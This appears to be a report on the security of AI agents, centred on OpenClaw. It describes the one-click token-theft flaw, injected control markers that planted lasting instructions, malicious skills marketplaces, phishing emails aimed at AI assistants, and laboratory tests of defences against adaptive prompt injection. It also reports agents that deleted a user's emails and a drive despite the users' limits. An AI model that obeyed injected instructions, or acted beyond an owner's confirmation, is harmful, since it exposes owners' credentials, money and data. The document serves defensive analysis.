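MITRE is an American non-profit organisation that maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four OpenClaw incidents. The best documented is CVE-2026-25253, which let an attacker take over an owner's computer after a single click on a link. (CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws.)

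OpenClaw's control page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it. According to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory in a database of open-source flaws, the page connected to this address immediately, without checking it, and sent the stored token. The page was designed as if only the owner would supply an address. An attacker could put their own server's address in a link and receive the token when the owner opened it, without the owner typing a password or approving anything.

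Most owners had set up the gateway to accept connections only from programs on the same computer. An attacker with a stolen token could still reach it through a web page open in the owner's browser, which ran on that computer. Browsers restrict what one website can do with another, but for WebSockets, a type of two-way connection, they rely on the receiving program to check which site is connecting. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's gateway didn't check, so the attacker's page could connect through the browser and present the token.

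The token gave the attacker the owner's rights over the gateway. The attacker could turn off the owner's approval prompts for dangerous commands, move commands out of the sandbox and onto the computer itself, and then run anything they liked. The sandbox's settings were available through the same interface, so the attacker did not need a flaw in the sandbox. OpenClaw had designed these protections to guard against a misbehaving agent, and they gave little protection against someone who held the owner's token.

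The advisory rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10. In the fixed version, 2026.1.29, the owner must confirm a new gateway address before the control page connects to it.

The patch left at least one route from a browser to the gateway open. Four weeks later, OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) described a related flaw. Version 2026.2.25 checks the calling website on browser connections that the earlier checks had missed, and limits repeated login attempts from a browser.

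### Software bugs and model weaknesses

A patch can remove a software bug completely, but a weakness in the model may only become harder to exploit. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the attack would still work on a model that never obeys injected instructions. The one-click attack would work on such a model. In depthfirst's version, the attacker ran commands through the gateway without involving the model. In a version by the security company Ethiack, the attacker sent the agent a request with the owner's credentials, so even a perfectly cautious model would have had little reason to refuse it.

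Another of MITRE's four cases would fail this test. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page whose text imitated the special markers that structure the model's input. When OpenClaw read the page, the model treated the text as genuine control information and called a tool that runs commands. The resulting program added instructions to the agent's future system prompts, so the attacker could keep sending the agent orders from a remote server.

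OpenClaw's developers could remove the imitation markers from web pages before passing the pages to the model. That would stop this version of the attack, but malicious instructions in ordinary words might still work. MITRE recommends limiting which tools an agent may call after reading untrusted data. This reduces the damage an attack can do but does not help the model recognise one.

Other agents have the same problem as OpenClaw. In an October 2025 report included in its *2025 Year in Review*, the security company Trail of Bits used prompt injection to bypass human approval and run commands on three agent platforms. Such an attack may exploit a bug in the approval check, which a developer can fix, but it starts when the model follows a stranger's instructions.

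Many flaws combine a misled model with a mistake in the agent's software. OpenClaw lets the model change some of the agent's settings but blocks changes to sensitive ones. According to GitLab's advisory database, the developers maintained the list of blocked settings by hand, and the program gained new settings faster than they updated the list. The model could therefore change settings that should have been protected. Snyk describes an attack on the same functions through a "prompt-injected model". Version 2026.4.23 fixed the incomplete list, so a misled model could no longer change those settings, although attackers could still mislead the model.

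GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) describes a similar flaw from July, in which OpenClaw could send the gateway's credentials to an address the model supplied. The address had to be on the same computer, so an attacker would also have needed a program there to receive the credentials.

In August 2026, a flaw was disclosed in NemoClaw, the version of OpenClaw with the most complete sandboxing in Pirch and colleagues' comparison. Waqas (2026) reports in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* that a mistake in NemoClaw's network configuration let websites reach Ollama, a program that runs language models on the owner's computer. As in the one-click attack, websites could reach a service meant to be local.

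A malicious site could then alter the model's template, which Ollama uses to assemble the model's input, to plant lasting instructions in the agent. The sandbox would still restrict the agent, but the agent would follow the attacker's instructions within those limits. Correcting the network configuration blocks this access, but an owner whose template had already been changed would also need to restore it.

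Other flaws in the software that connects agents to chat services are ordinary bugs. OpenClaw lets owners list the people who may request its more powerful actions. According to the security tracker of NixOS, a version of Linux, the identifier of a WhatsApp group could pass the check against this list between versions 2026.3.22 and 2026.6.6, so someone with less authority could request actions reserved for trusted senders. The model did not cause the bug, and a patch fixed it.

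### From discovery to installation

Two companies independently found the one-click flaw. One of them, Ethiack, used Hackian, an AI program that searches software for weaknesses. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) gives the times of the first steps. *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the release date, and *CVE-2026-25253* (NIST, 2026) is the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

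| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January, 13:21 | Hackian starts testing a running copy of OpenClaw |
| 26 January, 15:05 | Hackian confirms the flaw |
| 26 January, 18:02 | Ethiack reports it to the maintainers |
| 27 January, 17:12 | Ethiack submits a proposed fix at their request |
| 28 January, 21:32 | The maintainers add the fix to the main code |
| 30 January | The maintainers release version 2026.1.29 |
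| 1 February | depthfirst publishes its account; NIST's database lists the flaw |
| 2 February | GitHub's public database adds the advisory |
| 4 February | The University of Toronto warns its users |

The maintainers fixed the code about 51 hours after the report, which is fast for a project run largely by volunteers. Branquinho's article, dated 29 January, links to working attack code, but most owners could not install the fixed version until the next day. If the article included the link when it was first published, attackers had access to the code for a short time before most owners could install the fix.

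MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the flaw's official record, includes a 3 February assessment by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. CISA noted that a demonstration of the attack existed and that a successful attacker would gain total control, but attackers could not fully automate the attack. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) found no confirmed widespread exploitation. It told users to install the update and replace their tokens, because a stolen token could remain valid after the update.

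The same notice recommends turning off automatic downloads from npm, the public registry that distributes OpenClaw, because attackers had put malicious code into other npm packages in late 2025. An owner who follows this advice is safer from malicious updates but has to notice and install each security fix by hand.

The project's change of name made the fix harder to install. The project had distributed its software through npm as "clawdbot" but published the fix as "openclaw", a package that first appeared on 29 January, according to the package-tracking service DepScope (2026). Snyk's *clawdbot* shows that the old package's last version came out on 25 January, before the fix, so owners who updated "clawdbot" through npm would not get the fix. The OSV advisory could also confuse owners, since it lists the old package as fixed in 2026.1.29, a version missing from Snyk's list for that package.

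About four months after that last release, Snyk still listed two high-severity flaws in every version of "clawdbot", one of which could expose credentials. It also reported an average of about 14,000 downloads a week, but that average covers up to 12 months, including the busy weeks of January, so it does not show how many people were still installing the package in May. Snyk's automated assessment rated the package's maintenance "sustainable" because at least one new version had been released within a year.

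Installing the new package didn't always remove the old one. ClawDocs' unofficial *Migration Guide* describes computers on which both gateways tried to run. The old gateway kept the network port, and the new one restarted repeatedly, more than 53 times in one case. An owner could have installed the fixed version and still been using the vulnerable one.

People who get OpenClaw from another distributor may have to wait for that distributor to update its package. NixOS, for example, has its own maintainers for the OpenClaw package and tracks which versions are affected. Advisories don't show how many computers have received the fix.

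### The maintainers' position and later changes

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and a foundation took over OpenClaw. He answers the project's critics in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, on its website. Between 10 January and 30 April, the project received 1,309 security advisories on GitHub, which hosts its code. The maintainers published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. They closed 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Some of these reports treated the agent's ability to run commands as a flaw in itself, and others assumed the attacker already had the owner's token.

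The maintainers make these decisions using a trust model they wrote. Steinberger says that OpenClaw is "built for one trusted person per agent", and that anyone the owner shares the agent with also gets its access to tools. The release notes in *npm openclaw 2026.2.25* already described it as personal by default and shared installations as needing extra protection. The maintainers may therefore classify a report as invalid even if it accurately shows that one user of a shared agent can read another's files.

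He applies the same argument to *Agents of Chaos*, objecting that the researchers gave the agents administrator rights and broad shell access, with no sandbox and with guardrails disabled. His argument is a reasonable answer to the cases in which agents obeyed strangers who could talk to them directly, but a weaker one to indirect prompt injection, because an owner who shares the agent with nobody may still ask it to read email from strangers. OpenClaw's sandbox is also off by default.

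Since January, OpenClaw's maintainers have moved functions out of the core program and into plugins, so a fault in one is less likely to affect every user. They test the agent's behaviour on every proposed code change, and two people now handle releases instead of one. OpenClaw also increasingly gives the model a reference to a password or key instead of the secret itself. Unlike most of the other changes, this helps even when an attacker has misled the model, because the model can't reveal a password it never received.

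Trail of Bits later examined OpenClaw's code in a programme with OpenAI. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's own account, reports 24 confirmed flaws: two high-severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. In some cases, OpenClaw checked permission for one resource and then used another. In others, a permission was lost between the steps of a long request, or a running task kept access that the owner had withdrawn. Ordinary programs can have such bugs too, but an agent that works for hours through many tools gives them more chances to occur.

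The maintainers fixed these flaws in two releases, including OpenClaw 2.0 on 30 August. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, reports that version 2.0 added shared cloud sessions. These are hard to reconcile with the rule of one trusted person per agent. Steinberger advises groups to use separate agents and credentials wherever levels of trust differ, and to turn on the sandbox. In late September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed another high-severity flaw, a missing permission check in OpenClaw's connection to the workplace chat service Slack.

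### Why counting flaws doesn't rank products

Researchers find more flaws where they look harder. AISLE, a security company, spent about two weeks in February searching OpenClaw with an AI system and found the flaws behind 15 of the 73 advisories that the project had published by then. By the end of April there were 535. Steinberger calls every CVE against OpenClaw "a career trophy", and far more people and programs were examining the code by April, which must account for much of the increase.

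AI has made it easier to produce reports of security flaws, including bad ones. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes maintainers who have to separate real flaws from plausible false alarms. The curl project, which makes a widely used download tool, stopped paying for reports in January because so many were worthless. Steinberger says that OpenClaw now receives fewer reports because the software is safer, but the number would also fall if researchers lost interest.

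A closed product may have just as many flaws as an open one but a much shorter public list of them, because outsiders can't read its code and its developer can repair a server without publishing an advisory. The public knows about the flaws in Gemini's notifications because SafeBreach chose to publish them. OpenClaw's hundreds of advisories are therefore weak evidence that it is less safe to use than a commercial assistant with a short list.

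An advisory also doesn't show that anyone was attacked. MITRE labels most of the techniques in its OpenClaw investigation "demonstrated", meaning that researchers have made them work. It gives the stronger label "realized" to only a few, including attacks through third-party skills.

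## Malicious add-ons, exposed machines and reported harm

Malicious skills are easier to count than most attacks on agents because researchers can download a public marketplace and inspect everything in it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that in early 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, by uploading a single text file.

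### How many skills are malicious

At the start of February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 of these to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious skills had reached 824.

*ClawdPwned*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, evaluates 2,556 public ClawHub skills against the OWASP LLM Top 10, a list of common security risks in software built on language models. It identifies 49 as likely malicious, or 1.9% of the sample, compared with 11.9% in Koi's first audit.

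The two studies probably counted different things. Most of Koi's 341 skills are near-copies of one another, and the six outside ClawHavoc used only three other techniques. The 49 in *ClawdPwned* include a shopping skill that collects full card details and makes purchases by itself, and one that manipulates votes on Reddit, which mainly harms people other than its user. Timing could matter too, since a sample taken after ClawHub started removing the ClawHavoc skills would miss many of them. The paper's breakdown of attack mechanisms doesn't help explain the difference, because its percentages (92.4%, 90.5% and 69.6%) don't match any whole number of skills out of 49.

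The definition of "malicious" can change a count even more. The headline of Snyk's February 2026 audit refers to 1,467 "malicious payloads", but Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, cite Snyk for 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills. They also collected 703 malicious skills, which two researchers checked by hand.

| Count | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious | Likely bias |
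|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) | Counts each near-copy separately |
| Antiy CERT, a Chinese security team | 5 February | – | 1,184 | May include deleted skills |
| Snyk, confirmed payloads | 5 February | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) | Leaves out suspected cases |
| Koi, update | 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 (about 7.7%) | Koi sells protection against such skills |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | 2,556 | 49 (1.9%) | Includes skills that are only "likely" malicious |
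| Guo and colleagues | June | – | 703 | Search started from known cases |

A few accounts published most of these skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that Antiy traced the 1,184 skills to 12 accounts, one of which published 677. In the collection by Guo and colleagues, two accounts published 81%. Their method may explain part of that concentration, because they looked for skills that others had already flagged and then searched for more by the same accounts.

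Automatic scanners can't determine how many skills are malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 skills but doesn't estimate how many are malicious. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases. The most sensitive scanner that Guo and colleagues tested caught 98.4% of malicious skills but also flagged 937 of 4,000 popular skills they presumed harmless. If 100 skills in a marketplace of 10,000 were malicious, a scanner with those error rates would flag about 98 of them and about 2,300 harmless ones.

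ClawHub added scanning after the February reports. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked between February and May. ClawHub deleted them after Unit 42 reported them, but Unit 42 may not have found them all.

### Attacks through code and through instructions

An attacker can attack through either a skill's programs or its written instructions. Koi found two working skills for searching markets on the betting site Polymarket. The attacker had added one line, among hundreds of lines of working code, that contacted an outside server and let the attacker run commands on the owner's computer. The attack started whenever someone used the search, so a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it.

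The ClawHavoc skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube tools or software updaters, and relied on their instructions to get malware installed. The "Prerequisites" section included a step to install a helper program first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus programs can't open to scan. On a Mac, the instructions led to Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, documents and data from more than 60 cryptocurrency wallets. The owner might follow the instructions, as might an agent with a shell tool as part of its task.

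Guo and colleagues found a fake prerequisite in 86.3% of the 703 skills they studied. Only 12 were designed to take control of the agent itself. One changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that every later session would fetch and run the attacker's program, even if the owner never used the skill again. Another instructed the agent to explain nothing and only run the listed commands.

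*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a very different result, with prompt injection in 91% of malicious skills. The difference may depend on how researchers classify a fake prerequisite. It could count as prompt injection, because it is a stranger's instruction that an agent may obey, or as malware delivery, because criminals have long used the same kind of lure on people. Guo and colleagues class most of these skills as malware delivery.

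Attacks on the agent itself are rare, but they can work. Guo and colleagues used a language model to write malicious skills and ran them with a real coding agent in a sandbox. The intended behaviour occurred in 94.5% of the attacks through code and 75.8% of those through instructions. Such attacks may be rare because criminals prefer password-stealing programs that already make them money.

### Why downloads are not victims

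A malicious skill named "clawhub" after the marketplace had 7,743 downloads when Snyk identified it on 2 February, according to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026). ClawHub removed it the next day. The number of victims could be far smaller than the number of downloads, because download counts can be inflated. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the ClawHavoc attackers inflated their download counts and ratings to appear above legitimate skills. MITRE describes how researchers exploited flaws in the marketplace's software to give their test skill more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.

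Some genuine downloads come from security companies that want to inspect the skill. Installing a ClawHavoc skill also doesn't infect a machine unless a person or the agent then runs the fake helper program.

The share of malicious skills in a marketplace doesn't measure an owner's risk either. Snyk announced that a skill installed in the past month has a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw, which would be true only if people picked skills at random. If an owner installed ten skills, each with the 7.7% chance of being malicious that Koi's second count implies, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be 55% (1 − 0.923¹⁰). If only 0.1% of actual installations were of malicious skills, the chance would be 1%. ClawHub's public counts can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because attackers can inflate those counts.

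### Agents reachable from the internet

Some owners expose their agents themselves. OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default, but an owner who wants to use it from elsewhere may change that setting and make the control page visible to anyone on the internet. Companies that scan the internet can then find and count these exposed pages.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) reports 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January. Censys searched control-page titles for the project's two earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, so it would have missed pages with the new name, OpenClaw, which was one day old. longform.social (2026) gives a Censys figure of 63,070 for 31 March, from a method that recognises the software by its responses. A stricter search on the scanning service Shodan, which counts only machines that identify themselves as OpenClaw, found only a fraction of that number.

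The security company SecurityScorecard ran its own scan in February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, while *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* gives a figure more than three times as high for the same company's scan. Counts differ so much between methods and between reports that the rise in Censys's figures can't be read as simple growth.

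None of these counts has a reliable denominator. OX Security estimated from downloads that OpenClaw had 300,000 to 400,000 users in early February. If each user ran one copy, the first Censys figure would mean that 5% to 7% had exposed theirs. But one person can run several copies, and the user estimate is rough.

A visible control page may still require a token, but in some cases exposure gave access to the owner's accounts. MITRE reports that in January a security researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages and could read credentials for connected apps. The researcher also got full administrator rights inside the container, the isolated environment where the agent ran, by sending requests through the chat.

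There is less evidence that criminals have done the same. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches, but OpenClaw may not have caused those breaches or even been installed at the time. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which runs decoy computers to observe attackers, recorded 52 queries between 10 March and 13 April that mentioned OpenClaw or other AI products and companies. Someone was looking for such systems, but the log is not evidence that they broke into a real one.

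### Phishing emails written for assistants

Phishing emails try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, and some now also contain text meant for the recipient's AI assistant. In July 2025, the email security company Barracuda reported finding malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking messages (*Threat Spotlight*, 2025). It described a more elaborate campaign in October 2026.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) explains how that campaign worked. The email appeared to come from the recipient's own address and had a password-protected attachment that would steal credentials or install malware. If the recipient ignored it, hidden instructions could lead an assistant to call the email legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox. In another case, an invoice contained hidden instructions to add a false priority task of changing a supplier's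 payment details.

Barracuda did not say how many such emails it had found, and the examples do not show that any assistant followed the instructions. Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that hidden text reaches the model only if the email tool passes it on.

Some larger numbers reflect attempts to evade email filters rather than to instruct AI models. Microsoft's researchers built a search for invisible characters that can carry instructions to AI models. The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026) reports that matches rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 to over 1.3 million the next day. When Microsoft (2026) examined the emails, it found that the sender was using the characters to split words such as "funding" so that email filters wouldn't recognise them.

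That campaign sent between 1 million and 2.37 million messages per weekday at its height, according to The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026). Anyone who counted every match as an attack on an assistant would have mistaken it for a huge wave of prompt injection. *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) describes another campaign of over a million emails, which did try to manipulate the AI in email security filters, but not anyone's personal assistant.

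Ordinary companies also plant instructions for assistants. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. Clicking one of these buttons sends the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The aim is marketing rather than theft, but these instructions could bias the advice someone gets about health or money long after the click.

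### Stolen credentials and accidental damage

One of the skills in Koi's audit, a supposed weather tool called rankaj, did little more than read the file where OpenClaw kept its secrets and send the contents to an outside website. Cisco's researchers said OpenClaw had "already been reported to have leaked plaintext API keys and credentials", as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (2026). (API keys are passwords that programs use to access online services.) The quoted statement does not include how many owners were affected.

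In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen data, reported finding an OpenClaw user's configuration files among the data that a password-stealing program had taken from an infected computer. The files included the gateway token and the agent's cryptographic keys. The program collected them in a broad search for anything that looked valuable and had no special function for OpenClaw. The finding confirms the theft but not that anyone used the credentials.

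Other owners have lost data with no attacker involved. In the same month, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that OpenClaw had started deleting emails from her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Yue said the inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its conversation history and lost her instruction in the process.

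Late in 2025, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity reported on Reddit that the agent had erased an entire drive when asked to clear a project's temporary files. The user had chosen a mode in which the agent ran commands without asking. Both accounts come from the owners themselves and don't show how often such accidents happen. Neither case involved injected instructions, so better detection of them would not have helped. A backup, or a runtime that enforced confirmation outside the model, would have been more useful.

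### The field record and the laboratory

Laboratory attack success rates cover only agents that have already received an attack. Most field counts cover an earlier stage, such as the number of skills on offer, reachable machines or emails sent. Estimating the number of victims from a field count and a laboratory rate would therefore also require knowing how many agents encountered the attack and how often a successful attack led to a loss.

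The two kinds of evidence also concern different attacks. Laboratory studies have mostly tested whether models obey injected instructions, while most confirmed malicious skills deliver ordinary malware. A model that resists every injection offers little protection to an owner who installs the fake helper by hand or opens the control page to the internet. The small number of known prompt injection victims does not show that owners are safe, since someone whose password is stolen may never learn that an email to their assistant was the cause.

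The missing data is spread across different organisations. Agent developers can count active users and blocked attacks, marketplaces can separate installations from repeated downloads, and banks learn of some losses. MITRE invites organisations to report to its AI incident database, but accounts of harm to owners still mostly appear in security companies' blogs, news stories and social media posts. A common register would need to record which agent and version was involved, what access it had, what the owner lost, and whether the cause was an attack, a wrong setting or the agent's own mistake. To calculate a rate from those records, researchers would also need to know how many agents were in use and what they were doing.

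## How well defences work in tests

Few records link a defence to harm it prevented, so nearly all the evidence on defences comes from laboratory tests. A useful test measures how much a defence lowers the attack success rate and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

### Attackers who adapt

Many defences do very well in fixed tests but worse in adaptive ones. In a fixed test, researchers use attack texts that are not tailored to the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker, usually another language model, tries a text, learns whether it worked and rewrites it.

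*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two simple defences against both fixed and adaptive attacks. Spotlighting marks text so that the model can tell which parts to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks came from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents use simulated tools for tasks such as banking and travel. These attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

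The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is often smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared several defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and found that the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when attackers adapted. On a Llama model, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. But adaptive attacks still succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks.

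Tests in which attackers adapt to a defence are a better guide to how it would hold up against a determined attacker, because even someone who can't see how the agent on a victim's phone responds can install the same agent on their own phone and practise on it.

### Training models to ignore injected instructions

A model developer can train a model on examples of injected instructions and reward it for ignoring them. This requires no setup by the owner and no extra steps by the agent. Recent system cards show that attacks from a fixed collection now rarely work on the best models.

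In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked whether this means developers have solved the problem. They built 100 scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session. The attacker controls part of the booking tool's reply and succeeds if the agent then enters particular blood pressure readings in a health app. The researchers chose harmless goals for the attacker because a model might refuse a harmful action without recognising that the instruction came from a stranger.

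The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and their best attempts, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed when the attacking agents used Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model under attack | First 150 attempts | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
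| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

When the attackers used the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario. A model's result can therefore get worse when a better attacker appears, even if the model hasn't changed. Attackers also benefited from experience. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34% of scenarios when the attackers had a fixed list of strategies, but only 5% when they started with an empty list and added each strategy that worked.

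The tests were harsher than ordinary use because Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections outside the model and told the attackers how close each attempt had come. In a smaller test on AgentDojo with those protections on, a weaker attacker, allowed up to 25 attempts, succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't rely on training alone.

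### Warnings and filters

The easiest defence to add is a standing instruction that warns the model about injected text. *INFUSE* tested this and other defences on five models that control a computer through a shell, using the tasks on which agents were most vulnerable. Without a defence, 58.2% of attacks succeeded. The warning cut this to 14.3%, and labels showing where each piece of text came from cut it to about 26%. Rewording the untrusted text helped less and made two of the models more vulnerable. Two general-purpose safety classifiers, Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, still let about 44% of attacks succeed.

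The warning's effect on useful work varied widely between models. It raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion rate by 42 percentage points but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 17. The tests also used fixed attacks, and the results for spotlighting suggest that a warning would do much worse against an attacker who adapts.

A filter screens text before the agent reads it, and usually relies on a separate, smaller model. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models. The attacker had six rounds to improve each attack text and learned only whether it had worked. These are the results for three filters protecting an agent that used GPT-4o-mini.

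| Filter | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, so all three filters helped. But with PIGuard or ProtectAI, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks on every model, because these filters also removed text the agents needed.

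Ma and colleagues found that filters worked worst when the user left the most to the agent. A request to change an address to one given in full specifies everything. A request to pay the bill in a certain file specifies the action, but the agent must get the amount and payee from the file. A request to do everything on a to-do list leaves even the actions open. With PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of fully specified tasks and 54.2% of those with open actions. An attacker can write an extra to-do item as ordinary data, with no suspicious command for a filter to detect.

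Filters can also check a model's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence setups with more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A runtime could use the same method to stop a known password from leaving the device. It would be much harder to write code that recognises a payment the owner didn't want.

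### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design that Google researchers helped develop, lets untrusted text supply information but not choose actions. For the electricity bill, it would work like this:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program: search the messages, extract the bill's details, open the supplier's app and prepare the payment.
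2. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the messages and returns the amount and the payee.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and checks it against any security rules before each tool call.

A hidden instruction to forward a bank code may mislead the second model, but it can't add a "send message" step to a program that already exists. A hidden instruction could still make the second model return the wrong account number. Preventing that takes a security rule, such as allowing payments only to saved payees.

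In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents work together. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated the instruction as data, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which trusted the whole request and emailed the data to the outsider. Passing instructions and data through separate channels reduced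 the attack's success rate to 0.0%. Agents also completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

This design is harder to use for screen control, because the planning model has to write its program without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for everything that might happen, such as a cookie banner appearing or a click failing. A second model then looked at the screen and answered the questions written into the plan. The plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with about five in AgentDojo.

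The researchers report that this version keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models. They measured this on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, and counted a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. An agent that makes purchases can't safely try five times, and the protected agent completed 28% of the tasks on its first attempt. In a test with a smaller model, an agent with the defence used nearly twice as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while a similar design that plans one step at a time used almost 30 times as many.

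An attacker can still influence which part of the plan the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan already included closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. When another model checked the screen, it either missed fake banners or blocked too many real ones.

### Sandboxes and permission rules

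A sandbox limits the damage a misled agent can do. Five of the 16 attacks by Pirch and colleagues tried to read secrets or change protected files and settings. All five worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. One worked on IronClaw, one on NemoClaw and none on Nanobot.

NemoClaw still failed against 11 of the 16 attacks. Its sandbox protects the computer but doesn't separate the skills and conversations inside it from one another, so one skill could read another's log. Its network filter blocked visits to arbitrary websites but not messages to strangers. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) makes the related criticism that OpenClaw's defences mostly limit the damage a bad skill can do instead of checking that the skill does exactly what it should.

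Agents can complete almost as many tasks in a sandbox as without one if they don't need anything outside it, but someone has to turn the sandbox on. When Pirch and colleagues tested Nanobot, its sandbox worked only on Linux, and the developers had left it off by default so that the program would also run on Windows and macOS.

Permission rules can restrict an agent more narrowly than a sandbox does. Progent, for example, limits the agent to the tool calls that a request should need. In the GPT-4o-mini tests, it reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 52.4% to 7.7%. Across the models Ma and colleagues tested, it lowered the task completion rate by at most seven percentage points. DRIFT, which also ties tool calls to the request, had a similar attack success rate of 6.4%, but it lowered task completion by 18 points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

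ROPE, another of the ten defences, accepts a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it came from the user. This rule would stop a forged bill from redirecting a payment. Unless it allowed exceptions, it would also stop the agent from paying a new supplier whose account number appears only in a genuine bill.

Broad limits can even help an attacker, as Qian and colleagues found when app restrictions made their redirected taps more reliable.

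### App functions and platform protections

Functions that an app declares give the runtime more to check than taps do. A "send message" function takes a recipient and a text, so a rule can forbid messages to unknown numbers. A tap has only a position, and Foerster and colleagues note that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. An attacker also can't redirect a function call by switching apps at the last moment, as they can with a tap.

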